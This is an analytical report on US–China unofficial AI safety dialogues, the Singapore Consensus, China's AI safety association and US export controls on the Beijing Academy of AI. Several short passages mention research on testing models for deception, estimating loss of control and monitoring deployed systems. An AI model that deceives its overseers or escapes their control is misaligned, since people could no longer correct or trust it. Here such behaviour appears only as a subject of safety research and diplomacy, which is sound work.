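A sceptic can object that a signature means little, because it commits no government or company to anything and the signatory gains a trip and some publicity. Signatures on expert statements usually bind only the individual. NTI's *Statement on Biosecurity Risks at the Convergence of AI*, which Yao, Zeng and Tse signed, states that affiliations "do not imply institutional endorsement". Two prominent employees of Chinese AI companies signed the Beijing call for developers to spend a third of their research budgets on safety. The Venice and London statements did not record whether their companies, or any others, had done so.

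A scientist's signature is evidence that they fear AI only if a scientist who doesn't would be less willing to sign. Russell's signature adds little because he has argued for strict safety rules for years. Signing a statement about existential risk seems riskier for a Chinese scientist, since the government might disapprove. But the risk is smaller when senior officials attend the meeting and praise the text. Their approval is some evidence of what Beijing tolerates, and also makes the signature weaker evidence of what the scientist believes.

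Signatures are most informative when the text could hurt the signatory's own side. In England, Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang asked governments to register open-source copies of powerful models. The London statement, which both men also signed, describes the release of open-weight models as irreversible and as a particularly important case for delay. Several Chinese developers release their models this way, so a statement designed to serve them would not have included either passage. Tsinghua AIR, which Zhang founded, nevertheless published the full London text in Chinese and English.

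Repeated meetings may also have value beyond the signed statements. In March 2026, a month before the London meeting, Heide took a delegation to Beijing to discuss safety research with Yao and other scientists at Tsinghua, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). People who know each other can ask questions they would not put in a statement. Outsiders mostly cannot verify this benefit, as was also true of Pugwash.

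### Singapore as a host

In April 2025, Singapore's government hosted an AI conference that led to the Singapore Consensus, a list of research priorities instead of demands on governments. Eight experts planned the conference: Bengio, Russell, Ya-Qin Zhang, Xue Lan of Tsinghua, Max Tegmark of MIT, Dawn Song of Berkeley, Luke Ong of Singapore's Nanyang Technological University and Tegan Maharaj of the Canadian institute Mila. Choosing a neutral host did little to bring in leaders from outside the IDAIS group. All of the planners but Ong and Maharaj had signed or would sign an IDAIS statement, and Tse and Heide also contributed to the conference.

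The Singapore Consensus divides AI safety research into three areas. The first is assessing risk, for example by testing what a system can do and estimating how likely people are to lose control of it. The second is building trustworthy systems, which involves specifying what a system is for, designing it and checking that it works as specified. The third is keeping control once a system is in use, by monitoring individual systems and AI use more widely, and by studying how society can withstand failures.

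Rivals can share a research agenda more easily than a policy. A Chinese laboratory can use a better test for deception invented by Americans without either government changing a law. The host also affected the political risk. An American nonprofit organised the Beijing dialogue and a state-backed Chinese academy co-hosted it, so critics in Washington or Beijing could object to the other country's role. Neither objection applies to a conference run by Singapore, which has good relations with both countries.

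A government can also keep a project going without waiting for the next foundation grant. In July 2026 the Singapore AI Safety Institute published a new edition, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which also sorts the priorities by policy area so that officials can find the relevant ones. Singapore has its own interests, such as attracting AI companies and researchers, but these give it little reason to exaggerate either side's goodwill.

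The Singapore Consensus would require less of China and the United States than the IDAIS statements would, and the difference is clearest in how each uses the word "verification". In Venice, the scientists wanted methods that would let one state check another's claims about its AI, which an American official would need before trusting a Chinese promise to slow down. The Singapore Consensus's section on verification is about checking whether a system does what its designers intended. Chinese and American researchers can each work on that engineering question at home without letting the other side inspect anything.

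## Closed talks in Geneva and between Brookings and Tsinghua

Participants in two Track II channels at first kept even their meetings private, whereas the scientists who signed the IDAIS statements wanted people to read them. The Shaikh Group brought AI companies and Chinese experts together in Geneva in 2023, and the Brookings Institution and Tsinghua University have run a dialogue on AI and national security since 2019. A funder of the Brookings dialogue credits it with preparing the way for a statement on nuclear weapons by Presidents Biden and Xi. If that is right, the dialogue achieved more than anyone has shown the IDAIS statements did.

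### The Shaikh Group's meetings

OpenAI, Anthropic and Cohere sent scientists and policy experts to the meetings, which took place in July and October 2023. The Chinese participants came from Tsinghua and other state-backed institutions. Most of what the public knows comes from a January 2024 Financial Times report and other outlets' summaries of it. The summaries name the institutions but none of the people they sent.

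Firstpost's *US-based AI companies like OpenAI, Anthropic have been secretly engaging* (2024) reports that ByteDance, Tencent and Baidu did not take part in the talks, and that Google DeepMind received a briefing but did not attend. The Western companies were therefore talking to Chinese academics and policy experts, not to their main Chinese competitors. That reduced the risk of leaking commercial secrets to a rival, but nobody on the Chinese side could say with authority how ByteDance tested its models or promise that it would test them differently.

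Participants discussed misinformation, threats to social cohesion and investment in safety research. One attendee argued that international standards on safety and alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) were impossible "without agreement between this set of actors", according to The Virginia Star. Participants planned further meetings on technical ways to align AI systems with each society's laws and values. Engineers in both countries could share such methods without endorsing each other's laws. But Chinese law restricts political speech, so better methods for making models obey the law would also make censorship in China more effective.

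The summaries differ on how much the talks achieved. The Virginia Star reported that they had affected discussions around a UN Security Council meeting on AI in July 2023 and the British AI summit that November. The Asia Business Daily's *Advanced Technology Hegemony War US-China AI Safety 'Secret Meeting'* reported only that participants had exchanged opinions on proposals discussed at those events.

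The news reports also differ on what governments did. According to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Artificial intelligence, secret summit between US and Chinese companies*, an unnamed negotiator said the organisers had briefed White House, British and Chinese officials beforehand. Firstpost wrote that the talks had "received support" from the three governments. Il Sole's account is safer to rely on, because officials can listen to a briefing and raise no objection without supporting the talks.

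### Exposure in January 2024

The headlines of these summaries called the talks "secret" or said the companies had engaged "secretly", and The Virginia Star's said they had "worked covertly". Its article also reported that the White House had known about the plans. The participants hid the meetings from the public, but not from the governments whose laws and policies they might have undermined. That makes it much less likely that the American companies were acting without Washington's knowledge, though a Chinese participant could still have had private instructions.

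Firstpost reported that OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere and Tsinghua declined to comment. That left Shaikh and the anonymous attendees to explain the talks. The Chinese embassy in London said that China supported efforts to discuss AI governance. This statement may have helped the Chinese participants at home but was unlikely to reassure the companies' American critics.

### How the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue began

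The other channel started with a conference in Beijing in July 2019. After a session on AI, Brookings approached the chair of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy, the former vice foreign minister Fu Ying, and the two institutions held their first dialogue that October. The centre's deputy director, Xiao Qian, gave this account in a public webinar, transcribed in Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). The two institutions had held 14 rounds by June 2026, according to *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (Xiao, Sun and colleagues, 2026). The teams meet in third countries and met online during the pandemic.

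Chris Meserole, who helped start the dialogue at Brookings, told the webinar that the founders feared an arms race in which each side built up military AI because it saw the other doing so. They chose to start with two countries because they believed useful rules on nuclear weapons had first emerged between the superpowers and then spread.

Several of the American participants have worked in government, including Ryan Hass, David Edelman and Colin Kahl, who was an undersecretary of defence under Biden and by January 2025 had led the American delegation for a couple of years. The Chinese team includes Xiao and her colleagues Dong Ting and Lu Chuanying, and Xiao said it could draw on more than 20 other experts in China who did not attend every round. These connections give the dialogue a route to officials, but neither delegation can speak for its country's armed forces. When a journalist asked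 during the webinar how the two militaries' use of AI differed, nobody answered at first.

The Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation fund the dialogue, according to *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*, a Brookings commentary from spring 2024. Berggruen also co-hosted the IDAIS meeting in Venice. The Australian mining billionaire Andrew Forrest founded Minderoo, and Kahl said the dialogue would not be possible without its support. A private Australian donor is easier to defend in Washington and Beijing than either government would be. Forrest, like any named donor, still has an interest in the dialogue's reputation.

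### Memos, war games and definitions

The participants agreed at the outset not to publicise their work, and Meserole said a few years passed before they published anything about it. He also stressed the value of dinners and private conversations. The teams had met in person before the pandemic forced them online, and he thought those meetings had helped them keep going.

Before the early rounds, each side wrote memos for the other. Meserole thought the most useful ones described how AI systems fail. If American planners believe that China doesn't understand these failures and will deploy unsafe weapons, they have a reason to cut corners too, so as not to fall behind. A competent Chinese memo on the subject weakens that reason, but it shows only that its writers understand the problem. The people who buy weapons for the Chinese military may not have read it.

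The teams also used war games. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, who designed many of them, started with simple hypothetical cases, such as an accident with an AI-enabled conventional weapon. Even the first attempt included a case involving AI and nuclear weapons, and the designers were surprised that the participants were willing to discuss it. Schneider wrote the cases so that readers could not tell which country had suffered the accident. At in-person meetings, Americans and Chinese played on the same team. The two sides took turns choosing the scenarios, and each learned what the other feared most from the scenarios it chose.

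The most visible product is a pair of parallel glossaries, one by the American experts and one by the Chinese, because the teams wanted to compare their definitions, not merge them. Minderoo and Forrest have nonetheless described the product as a shared vocabulary. The American version, Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024), appeared that August and has grown twice since. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, the sides proposed 20 terms for AI risks and each defined nine of them, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)* (2025).

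The glossary's American definition of "existential risk" covers any event that would permanently harm at least 20% of the world's population, or immediately make half of the world's infrastructure or livable environment unusable. Many safety researchers reserve the term for human extinction or something close to it. Even two Americans could therefore agree that AI poses an existential risk and mean very different disasters. The glossary's definition of "loss of control" is closer to ordinary usage in the field.

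The American experts could take many of their definitions from Pentagon documents. Schneider noted in the webinar that the United States had published policies on military AI, while the American team was still waiting for comparable public documents from China. The Americans may therefore have learned more from the Chinese glossary than the Chinese learned from the American one. But scholars wrote the Chinese glossary, and nobody outside the Chinese government can be sure that the military uses the words in the same way.

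The discussions also revealed disagreements. Hass thought the Chinese participants seemed more sceptical about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds human abilities in all areas. In January 2025 Lu doubted that existing methods would lead to AGI, while Xiao said that Chinese scientists argued fiercely about the question. An American who had met only Lu would have got a misleading idea of Chinese opinion.

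### The nuclear statement of November 2024

Biden and Xi "affirmed the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" when they met in Lima, Peru, on 16 November 2024, according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden’s Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point.

The presidents mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons, so their sentence would allow AI to analyse radar warnings or recommend targets. Sun Chenghao, a colleague of Xiao's at the Tsinghua centre, wrote in the 2026 report that a complete ban on AI in nuclear command, control and communications was unrealistic. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a news report, described the sentence more broadly, as an agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control.

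The presidents also did not define "human control". The American glossary sets out three conditions for "meaningful human control" of a weapon: operators make informed and conscious decisions, they know enough to judge whether the action is lawful, and both the weapon's design and the operators' training are adequate. A leader with five minutes to respond to a false AI warning might keep control in the presidents' sense but know too little to judge whether the response is lawful.

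Forrest made the strongest claim for the dialogue. Caporn's *Andrew Forrest speaks out on concerns for unconstrained AI use* quotes him as saying that its work over several years had "underpinned the agreement". Forrest also said that the presidents were going to put in place a safe system for the use of nuclear weapons, although their statement created no system. Kahl, more careful, told the webinar that the principle had emerged as an area of agreement in the dialogue and that the participants were proud the presidents had endorsed it. Sun's account of the presidents' consensus does not credit the dialogue and calls Track II a "supplementary channel".

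Both teams of experts agreed before the presidents did that humans must keep control of the final decision to use nuclear weapons, as Brookings announced in its spring 2024 commentary. But the idea was already on the official agenda. In June 2023, Biden's national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, had suggested requiring "a human in the loop" for nuclear weapons, according to Deccan Herald's *US will try to bring China into arms control talks*. Before Biden and Xi met that November, the South China Morning Post predicted a pledge on AI and nuclear weapons, as Breaking Defense noted, but they made none. Lawfare's *Too Much Too Soon* cites a New York Times report that the two sides set up no formal talks on the subject and left it to Sullivan and China's top foreign policy official, Wang Yi.

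Brookings did not say when the two teams reached their agreement. They could have given officials the idea if they agreed in 2021, but if they agreed after Sullivan's speech, the American team may just have tested its own government's proposal on the Chinese team. A dated memo from the dialogue could help settle this, but the participants have kept their early memos private.

The official channel could have produced the statement without help from Brookings. Sullivan and Wang had a year to work on it. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi can do AI safety* mentions that the governments also set up a working group on nuclear command and control in 2024. After Sullivan briefed the press in Lima, CEPA's *China, the US, and Averting Nuclear Gotterdammerung* concluded that the governments had held much deeper talks than outsiders guessed.

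The promise also required little of either president, since neither had to give up a weapon or admit an inspector, and few leaders would want AI to start a nuclear war without their approval. Sullivan called the promise a "straightforward proposition" and said that neither country had been about to give AI control of its weapons, according to The Star's *Biden, Xi agree they won’t give AI control over nuclear weapons* (2024).

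The best remaining argument for the dialogue's influence is that it made the proposal less risky to put forward. After the failure of November 2023, an American official might have hesitated to raise the subject again. Hearing from Kahl's team that well-connected Chinese experts accepted the principle would have been some reassurance. This is plausible, but neither Forrest nor Kahl named an official who had used the dialogue's work in this way. The sequence shows that the experts anticipated the presidents' statement, but not whether the presidents would have made it anyway.

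### What secrecy protects

Privacy lets people consider ideas that their governments have not approved. Edelman argued in Brookings' podcast *From Geneva* (2026) that governments have "total deniability" about what a Track II dialogue produces, so they can adopt or ignore its ideas. A Chinese scholar who explored in public how an AI error might lead to nuclear war could seem to be criticising the military, but can play through the same error in one of Schneider's games without anyone quoting the result.

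Confidentiality protected the participants mainly from the press, public criticism and having a stray remark quoted years later. Chinese officials knew about the Geneva meetings in advance, so it did not hide participants from the authorities best able to punish them. Prior approval from Beijing probably protects them more. At an event in October 2026, Brookings fellow Kyle Chan spoke of the importance of a "green light from the top in China" for official talks, according to China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026). Unofficial participants have at least as much reason to want one.

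Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking what intermediaries say about themselves. They cannot test Forrest's claim against the dialogue's records, for example, or tell whether participants gave too much away. *Topics for track IIs*, published by IAPS, the think tank behind the guide for organisers, warns that such talks could reveal AI capabilities that a government has national security reasons to keep confidential. A participant wrongly accused of this would struggle to disprove it without breaking the confidentiality rule.

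The two channels fared differently when they became public. Reporters broke the news of the Geneva talks, while Brookings and Tsinghua chose when to reveal theirs, first with a commentary, then the glossaries and then the webinar. *‘No Harm to Citizens’* (Condon, 2025), an admiring article in an Australian newspaper, still described the dialogue as "meeting secretly on 11 occasions". Brookings and Tsinghua probably benefited from controlling the timing and from having a presidential statement to point to. A think tank that talks to Chinese scholars also arouses less suspicion than a company with valuable technology to lose.

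Other organisers have published more without recording who said what. The National Committee on U.S.-China Relations' *Consensus Agreement* (2025) lists the members of both delegations to off-the-record talks in Beijing on semiconductors, AI and other digital subjects, along with their joint recommendations. Participants in another US–Chinese dialogue on AI spoke to a reporter before they met in Thailand in May 2024, according to DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024).

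An organiser can also describe the discussion afterwards. In AFP's *US and China hold first informal nuclear talks in five years*, the American organiser of a semi-official nuclear dialogue said Chinese participants were "absolutely convinced" they could win a conventional fight over Taiwan without nuclear weapons. The public learned something about what the Chinese side wanted Americans to believe, but such a disclosure may make participants more guarded at the next meeting, especially if the Chinese participants did not expect their remarks to be published.

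Publishing the names, funders, dates and agenda of a meeting would answer many of the questions that critics asked about Geneva, while keeping the conversation private. The main burden would fall on Chinese participants whose names became public. An organiser could let them decide whether to be named, or publish only their institutions, which the press discovered anyway.

### A defence that works only in Washington

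Jeannette Chu, the senior export control attaché at the US embassy in Beijing from 2005 to 2010, defended dialogue on different grounds at an Asia Society event in San Francisco in July 2026. She argued that talking to Chinese officials shows Americans where China is going with AI and what its "successes and failures" are. According to Chow, Chu asked whether Americans wanted to cut themselves off from understanding China's vulnerabilities, "much less how to exploit it".

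This is a sensible reply to Americans who think talks benefit only China. Learning how a rival's systems fail can help a country avoid mistaking an accident for an attack, and officials who refuse to meet the other side give up one way of learning this. Chinese participants benefit too, because they learn about American failures.

The same words would confirm what suspicious officials in Beijing already believe. Sullivan has said that China's leaders naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap", according to the report on fears of an AI breakthrough. Now a former official who worked on export controls has described talks as a way to find weaknesses and exploit them. A security officer could easily turn her argument against a Tsinghua scholar who had written a memo for Americans on how AI systems fail. A memo that covered only general problems known to engineers everywhere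 would be harmless and probably useful to both countries, but one that described faults in Chinese weapons would be intelligence. Because the memos are private, the scholar could not point to a published text to show which kind it was.

Edelman's case for the dialogue would be easier to repeat in both capitals. He told the podcast that it rests on mutual interest, not mutual trust, since both countries fear that terrorists or criminals will use AI to make biological weapons or attack computer systems. Chan follows similar reasoning in proposing that the official talks begin with "selective sharing" about incidents, including discussions that use only public information. A Chinese participant could defend such an exchange to a security officer more easily than a private memo, though Americans would learn less from it about the weaknesses that interested Chu.

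## State-backed partners: China's AI safety association and the sanctioned Beijing Academy

Fu Ying's centre at Tsinghua could discuss military AI with Brookings but had no authority to speak for China. In February 2025 she became the main public advocate of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which says it speaks for China. In March the United States sanctioned one of the association's eight members, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which had co-hosted the 2024 dialogue that produced the five red lines. Foreign researchers now had a Chinese counterpart with official backing, but the sanctions gave them a legal reason to be careful in dealing with the academy.

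### How foreign institutes led to a Chinese one

Britain and the United States announced the first government AI safety institutes at the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023. Britain had invited China despite fierce objections. A small group of well-connected Chinese experts then set out to create an equivalent. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) reconstructs their effort from dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese media reports and party documents.

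In June 2024, at the Beijing Academy's annual conference, several Chinese speakers welcomed the idea of a Chinese AI safety institute in reply to comments by Max Tegmark. A month later, the Communist Party's leaders adopted the goal of an "AI safety supervision and regulation system" without saying which dangers it should cover. Groups in Beijing and Shanghai set up their own institutes, and websites appeared that claimed to represent a national institute. In San Francisco that November, nine countries and the European Union launched an international network of safety institutes. China was not a member, though individual Chinese experts joined some meetings, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China's new AI safety institute?* (2025).

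CnAISDA debuted three months later at a side event of the Paris AI summit. Andrew Yao and Xue Lan, who had both signed IDAIS statements, spoke there.

This sequence is good evidence that foreign forums gave the Chinese experts a model and an opportunity, since China could not create a counterpart to other countries' institutes unless those institutes existed. Chinese companies' safety promises have a similar origin. In December 2024, 17 companies signed commitments that closely resembled those that developers from several countries had made in Seoul that May. Concordia AI reported that the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, the industry ministry's think tank, referred to OpenAI's and Anthropic's safety frameworks when it asked the signatories to share their methods.

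Singer and colleagues had some stake in finding that ideas spread this way. Guest had co-written the guide that recommends AI safety dialogues, and Carnegie, their publisher, hosts such meetings. But they also concluded that the Chinese government probably backed CnAISDA mainly to gain a place in international discussions, a finding that advocates of dialogue would not welcome. The experts may have won support for a safety body by offering the state a way into those discussions.

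### A network without staff

CnAISDA's eight members are existing institutions:

- Research institutions: Tsinghua University, Peking University and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences
- State-backed laboratories: the Beijing Academy, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute
- Think tanks under the industry ministry: the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology and the China Center for Information Industry Development

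The last of these surprised Singer and colleagues because it had played little part in international AI policy. It coordinates more than 20 organisations, including the Chinese semiconductor association, and serves the military industry. Singer and colleagues suggest it might provide administrative support or speak for economic development in a group that otherwise favours safety. Its military work would give an American critic reason to be suspicious even if the Beijing Academy had not been listed.

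The British institute began with £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. In June 2025 CnAISDA seemed to have no staff, research teams or budget of its own, and it used Tsinghua's address and telephone number. Its website was only in English, which suggests that its founders had foreigners in mind more than Chinese companies. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, found little change that autumn, but reported that an official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, had publicly confirmed the government's backing. It remained unclear which ministry, if any, supervised CnAISDA.

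Several of CnAISDA's members test AI models, although CnAISDA itself does not. Their tests range from whether a model would help someone make dangerous chemicals to whether it says things Beijing considers harmful to China's image.

CnAISDA also describes itself slightly differently in English and Chinese. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first. In the document it presented in Paris, it calls for "early warning thresholds" for AI systems that might cause a catastrophe in the English text, but only for early warnings in the Chinese. A threshold requires somebody to choose a measurable limit, so an English reader would think the association was closer to the IDAIS scientists' demands than a Chinese reader would.

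### Its standing by late 2026

At Shanghai's World AI Conference in July 2025, CnAISDA hosted the conference's first plenary session on AI safety, according to Concordia AI. It also presented a slightly expanded version of the companies' commitments. DeepSeek had signed the original but was missing from the new list.

At the same conference a year later, CnAISDA held a closed evening meeting on AI safety and critical infrastructure. More than 70 people took part, including members of British, American and Indian delegations and science officials from foreign embassies, according to *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on "Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure"* (2026), by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). Three of the four co-hosts were parts of Tsinghua, so CnAISDA probably still relied on its members to do its work.

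Those members were also becoming more active on their own. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes how the industry ministry's think tank invited companies to register for a first round of 2026 safety assessments. In Graylin, Triolo and colleagues (2026), *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, the technology analyst Paul Triolo says that Shanghai builds the tools for testing models while Beijing defines the risks. He considers Shanghai AI Laboratory perhaps the most technically capable evaluator in China, but he found little public evidence that it could demand access to another developer's unreleased model or that a bad result would delay a release. The laboratory also develops its own models, so it would be evaluating its competitors.

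Triolo thought President Xi's speech at the conference showed that foreigners should now take China's safety community seriously. His co-author Alvin Wang Graylin left the same conference less encouraged. Graylin's contacts close to the regulators still understood "safety" mainly as security and control of information, and he expected proposals about losing control of AI to make little progress. The two men may have met different people. CnAISDA's experts speak at the sessions that foreigners attend, but other officials write the rules, so a visitor who knew only the association could overestimate how far its concerns had spread.

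### What an official counterpart changes for intermediaries

CnAISDA makes it easier to reach people with authority. A foreign safety institute no longer has to guess which Chinese organisation has permission to talk to it. Xue advises the State Council, China's cabinet, so what foreigners tell him could plausibly reach the government. A Chinese scientist also takes less political risk by attending a state-backed association's meeting than one arranged by an American nonprofit.

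The same backing probably makes participants less candid. Someone who speaks for a body "representing China" has to consider Chinese interests as well as the evidence. In her newspaper article about CnAISDA's launch, Fu argued that open-source models, which Chinese companies often release, have safety advantages because outsiders can spot their problems. She challenged Bengio, who has warned that releasing powerful models could be catastrophic. As an individual scientist, Yao, another of CnAISDA's leading experts, could sign the London IDAIS statement, which warned about such releases, but it is hard to imagine the association publishing the same warning.

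CnAISDA is therefore a good source on what Beijing is willing to tell foreigners, but it offers little information about which Chinese companies are careless. I-AIIG's account of the July meeting lists the topics and speakers but no disagreements. Concordia's monitoring platform, by contrast, identifies the models that perform badly.

An official counterpart might also displace independent intermediaries. Foreign governments have limited time for meetings, and a Chinese ministry could tell scientists to use the approved channel. There was little sign of this by late 2026. Concordia, which does not belong to CnAISDA, still held its own forum at the July conference and briefed OpenAI's staff in October. An association without staff would also struggle to produce a regular newsletter or test dozens of models.

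Governments are more likely competitors. In September 2026, American and Chinese officials discussed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (Lim and Kok, 2026). If the system works, neither country would need an intermediary to pass on an urgent warning. It would not replace the slower work of explaining a Chinese standard or comparing test results.

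China also launched an intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, in Shanghai in July 2026. It had 29 founding members, including Russia, Pakistan and Brazil, according to China Economic Review's *China establishes AI governing body with 29 founding nations* (2026). No major Western democracy joined. Its early plans concern training and infrastructure for developing countries, so it competes more with CnAISDA for Beijing's attention than with Concordia for an American audience.

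### Why Washington listed the Beijing Academy

The Beijing Academy, founded in 2018, develops AI models and brings researchers together at its annual conference. On 25 March 2025 the US Commerce Department included it among 80 additions to the Entity List, a register of foreign bodies that need special permission to receive American goods and technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced the additions in *Commerce Further Restricts China's Artificial Intelligence and Advanced Computing Capabilities* (2025).

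The Bureau of Industry and Security's legal notice, *Additions to the Entity List* (2025), gives the reasons for the listing in two sentences. It states that the Academy and a company, Beijing Innovation Wisdom Technology, acquired or tried to acquire American items "in support of China's military modernization", and that they developed large AI models and advanced computing chips for defence. The notice gives no evidence for this. Both organisations have addresses on the same floor of a Beijing building, which suggests a connection, but the notice does not separate their actions, so it is unclear whether the Academy itself is accused of developing chips.

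A listing is also the decision of a committee of officials, not a court. The committee needs "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that an organisation has acted against American interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. It can add a name by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

The Academy said it was "shocked" and called the decision wrong and "without any factual basis" (ABC News, *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*). It described itself as non-governmental and demanded that Washington reverse the decision (Chen, *Beijing research lab says inclusion on export control list undermines global AI cooperation*). It also pointed to its public research, its roughly 200 openly released models and its part in international dialogues on AI safety (Cheng, 2025, *Beijing AI academy slams inclusion on US Entity List*).

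None of this disproves the accusation, because an institute can publish most of its work and still build something for the military. Attending a safety dialogue is also not evidence of what it has bought. The US government, though, published nothing specific for the Academy to rebut. The military link is an official allegation that outsiders cannot check, but it deserves some weight because American agencies may hold intelligence they won't release.

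### What the listing forbids and what it leaves lawful

The Entity List controls what can be transferred to the Academy. A separate law on foreign agents covers political work. An American researcher who wants to cooperate with the Academy can work through the rules in order.

1. Decide whether anything will pass to the Academy that US export rules cover. They cover American goods, software and unpublished technical information, wherever these are in the world.
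2. Check foreign-made items too. The Academy's entry has a "footnote 4" designation, which brings in some products made abroad with American technology. Crowell & Moring's *The Trump Administration Targets China, Iran and Pakistan* (2025) notes that this makes the range of restricted items even broader.
3. If the rules cover the item and the Academy is a party to the transaction, apply for a licence. This applies to every covered item, even an ordinary computer that other Chinese buyers could get freely.
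4. Expect a refusal, because the Bureau reviews applications with a "presumption of denial".

Published research and software generally fall outside the export rules altogether. The listing also does not forbid non-commercial contact, as AI Frontiers points out. The main cases look like this:

| Activity with the Academy | Effect of the listing |
|---|---|
| Sending it an American server or commercial software | Needs a licence, which the Bureau will probably refuse |
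| Giving it unpublished American code for testing a model | Probably needs a licence |
| Explaining a company's unpublished technical methods in a meeting | May need a licence, because speech can transfer technology |
| Discussing published papers or government policy | Lawful without a licence |
| Signing a public statement with its staff | Lawful without a licence |
| Downloading a model it has released | Lawful without a licence |

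A policy dialogue is therefore easy to keep within the law, but a technical safety workshop is harder. Suppose an American laboratory has an unpublished test of whether a model can help design a pathogen. Sharing it with the Academy might make Americans safer, but the listing has no exception for safety work. The laboratory could publish the test, but then anyone trying to make a model more dangerous could use it too.

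The listing applies to the Academy, not to CnAISDA as a whole. Anyone giving unpublished American software to the association would still have to consider whether the Academy might receive it.

### Why institutions may withdraw further than the law requires

The AI Frontiers article calls the listing's exact boundaries unclear for a technical topic like AI and predicts a chilling effect. Institutions also have an incentive to be cautious, because a deliberate breach of the export rules can bring a prison sentence of up to 20 years. A university lawyer may have to answer for approving a doubtful meeting but will rarely be criticized for cancelling a harmless one. Large companies can pay specialists to check each slide of a presentation, but a small nonprofit may find it cheaper to invite someone else. Donors and members of Congress may also treat the list as a general blacklist, regardless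 of what the regulations prohibit.

The Wire China's *Freezing China Out of Setting the Rules for AI* (2025) predicted that the Academy's listing would make it harder for countries to work together on AI's risks, and Singer and colleagues thought it could hinder contact with CnAISDA's members. Both predictions were made within three months of the listing. A record of cancelled visits or rejected invitations would be good evidence of withdrawal. The Academy did not host another IDAIS meeting, but the next one in China took place in Shanghai, where local institutions were the natural hosts. The Academy was still on CnAISDA's list of members in July 2026, when members of an American delegation attended the association's closed meeting, so at least some Americans had not avoided the whole network.

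That summer, Graylin's Chinese contacts asked most often for removal from American blacklists. They presented it as an easy way for Washington to show goodwill, and Graylin favours a conditional trial with a few non-sensitive firms. The Academy would be a difficult candidate because the allegation against it concerns defence work, and the Defense Department sits on the committee that would have to agree unanimously.

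### The report on joint research with Chinese laboratories

In December 2025 the Human Rights Foundation, a New York group that campaigns against authoritarian governments, accused Western universities of helping China's surveillance system. Its *HRF-Sponsored Research Reveals Western Funding Ties to China's State-Backed AI Labs* (2025) announced a report funded by the foundation and written by Strategy Risks, a business intelligence firm.

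Strategy Risks took two state-backed institutions as case studies, Zhejiang Lab and the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute. It looked at who had co-written papers with them and which funders the papers acknowledged. The two had published about 11,000 papers between 2020 and August 2025, roughly 3,000 of them with overseas co-authors, according to NTD's *Western Universities Freely Share AI Research With Chinese Labs* (2025). Neither institution belongs to CnAISDA. The Shanghai institute is separate from the similarly named Shanghai AI Laboratory, the IDAIS co-host.

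The report's best evidence is about the institutions' connections. Since 2020 the Shanghai institute's director has been a senior scientist from the state electronics company that built a policing system used for mass detention in Xinjiang. Zhejiang Lab has six partner institutes in the Chinese military. Some of the joint research, such as software that tracks several people through a crowd, also has an obvious police use.

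The headline figure shows much less because it covers papers with any overseas co-author, on any subject, not just surveillance research or work with famous universities. A short statement by the Human Rights Foundation obscured this by referring to 3,000 papers written with "leading universities including MIT, Stanford, and Oxford". For the Shanghai institute, the press release reports 17 acknowledgments of funding from three American agencies.

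The press release also gives a misleading example, describing a program called AlphaTracker as capable of monitoring "individuals in crowded or obscured settings". NTD's article explains that AlphaTracker is a tool for analysing animal behaviour. Software that can tell animals apart might help someone write software that tells people apart, but that possibility is not evidence that the police have used AlphaTracker.

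### Telling safety research from surveillance research

Strategy Risks argues that the danger comes from a laboratory's ties to the security state, whatever a project's subject. That rule is reasonable for a university deciding whose reputation to improve, but less useful for deciding whether particular research would help the police, because it treats a study of animals and a study of crowds alike.

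It is more direct to ask what a security service could do with the result. It could use better tracking software to identify more protesters, but it would have almost no use for a test that shows a developer whether its chatbot explains how to make nerve gas.

Some safety work is harder to classify, because censors can also use methods for making models obey rules, and software that identifies dangerous users can also identify dissidents. Even neutral testing tools have this problem. Inspect, the British safety institute's testing software, runs whatever questions its user chooses. Shanghai AI Laboratory has used Inspect, but it needed no special relationship with the institute to get it, because the institute releases the software openly.

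Intermediaries can reduce the problem by choosing subjects for joint work that are of little use to a censor, such as accidental loss of control or test questions about pathogens. Work on identifying users or classifying their messages is very useful to a censor, even when the researchers call it safety research.

### The letters to nine American companies

On 29 April 2026 two Republican senators, Chuck Grassley and Jim Banks, wrote to nine American technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The text is in *Senator Banks Raises Concerns Over Chinese Espionage Targeting U.S. Artificial Intelligence Sector* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026). The senators asked how the companies protect their model weights, the files that hold what an AI system has learned. A thief who copies these files has the finished product. Axios reported in *Senators interrogate AI firms on China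 safeguards* that the senators were concerned about insiders as well as hackers.

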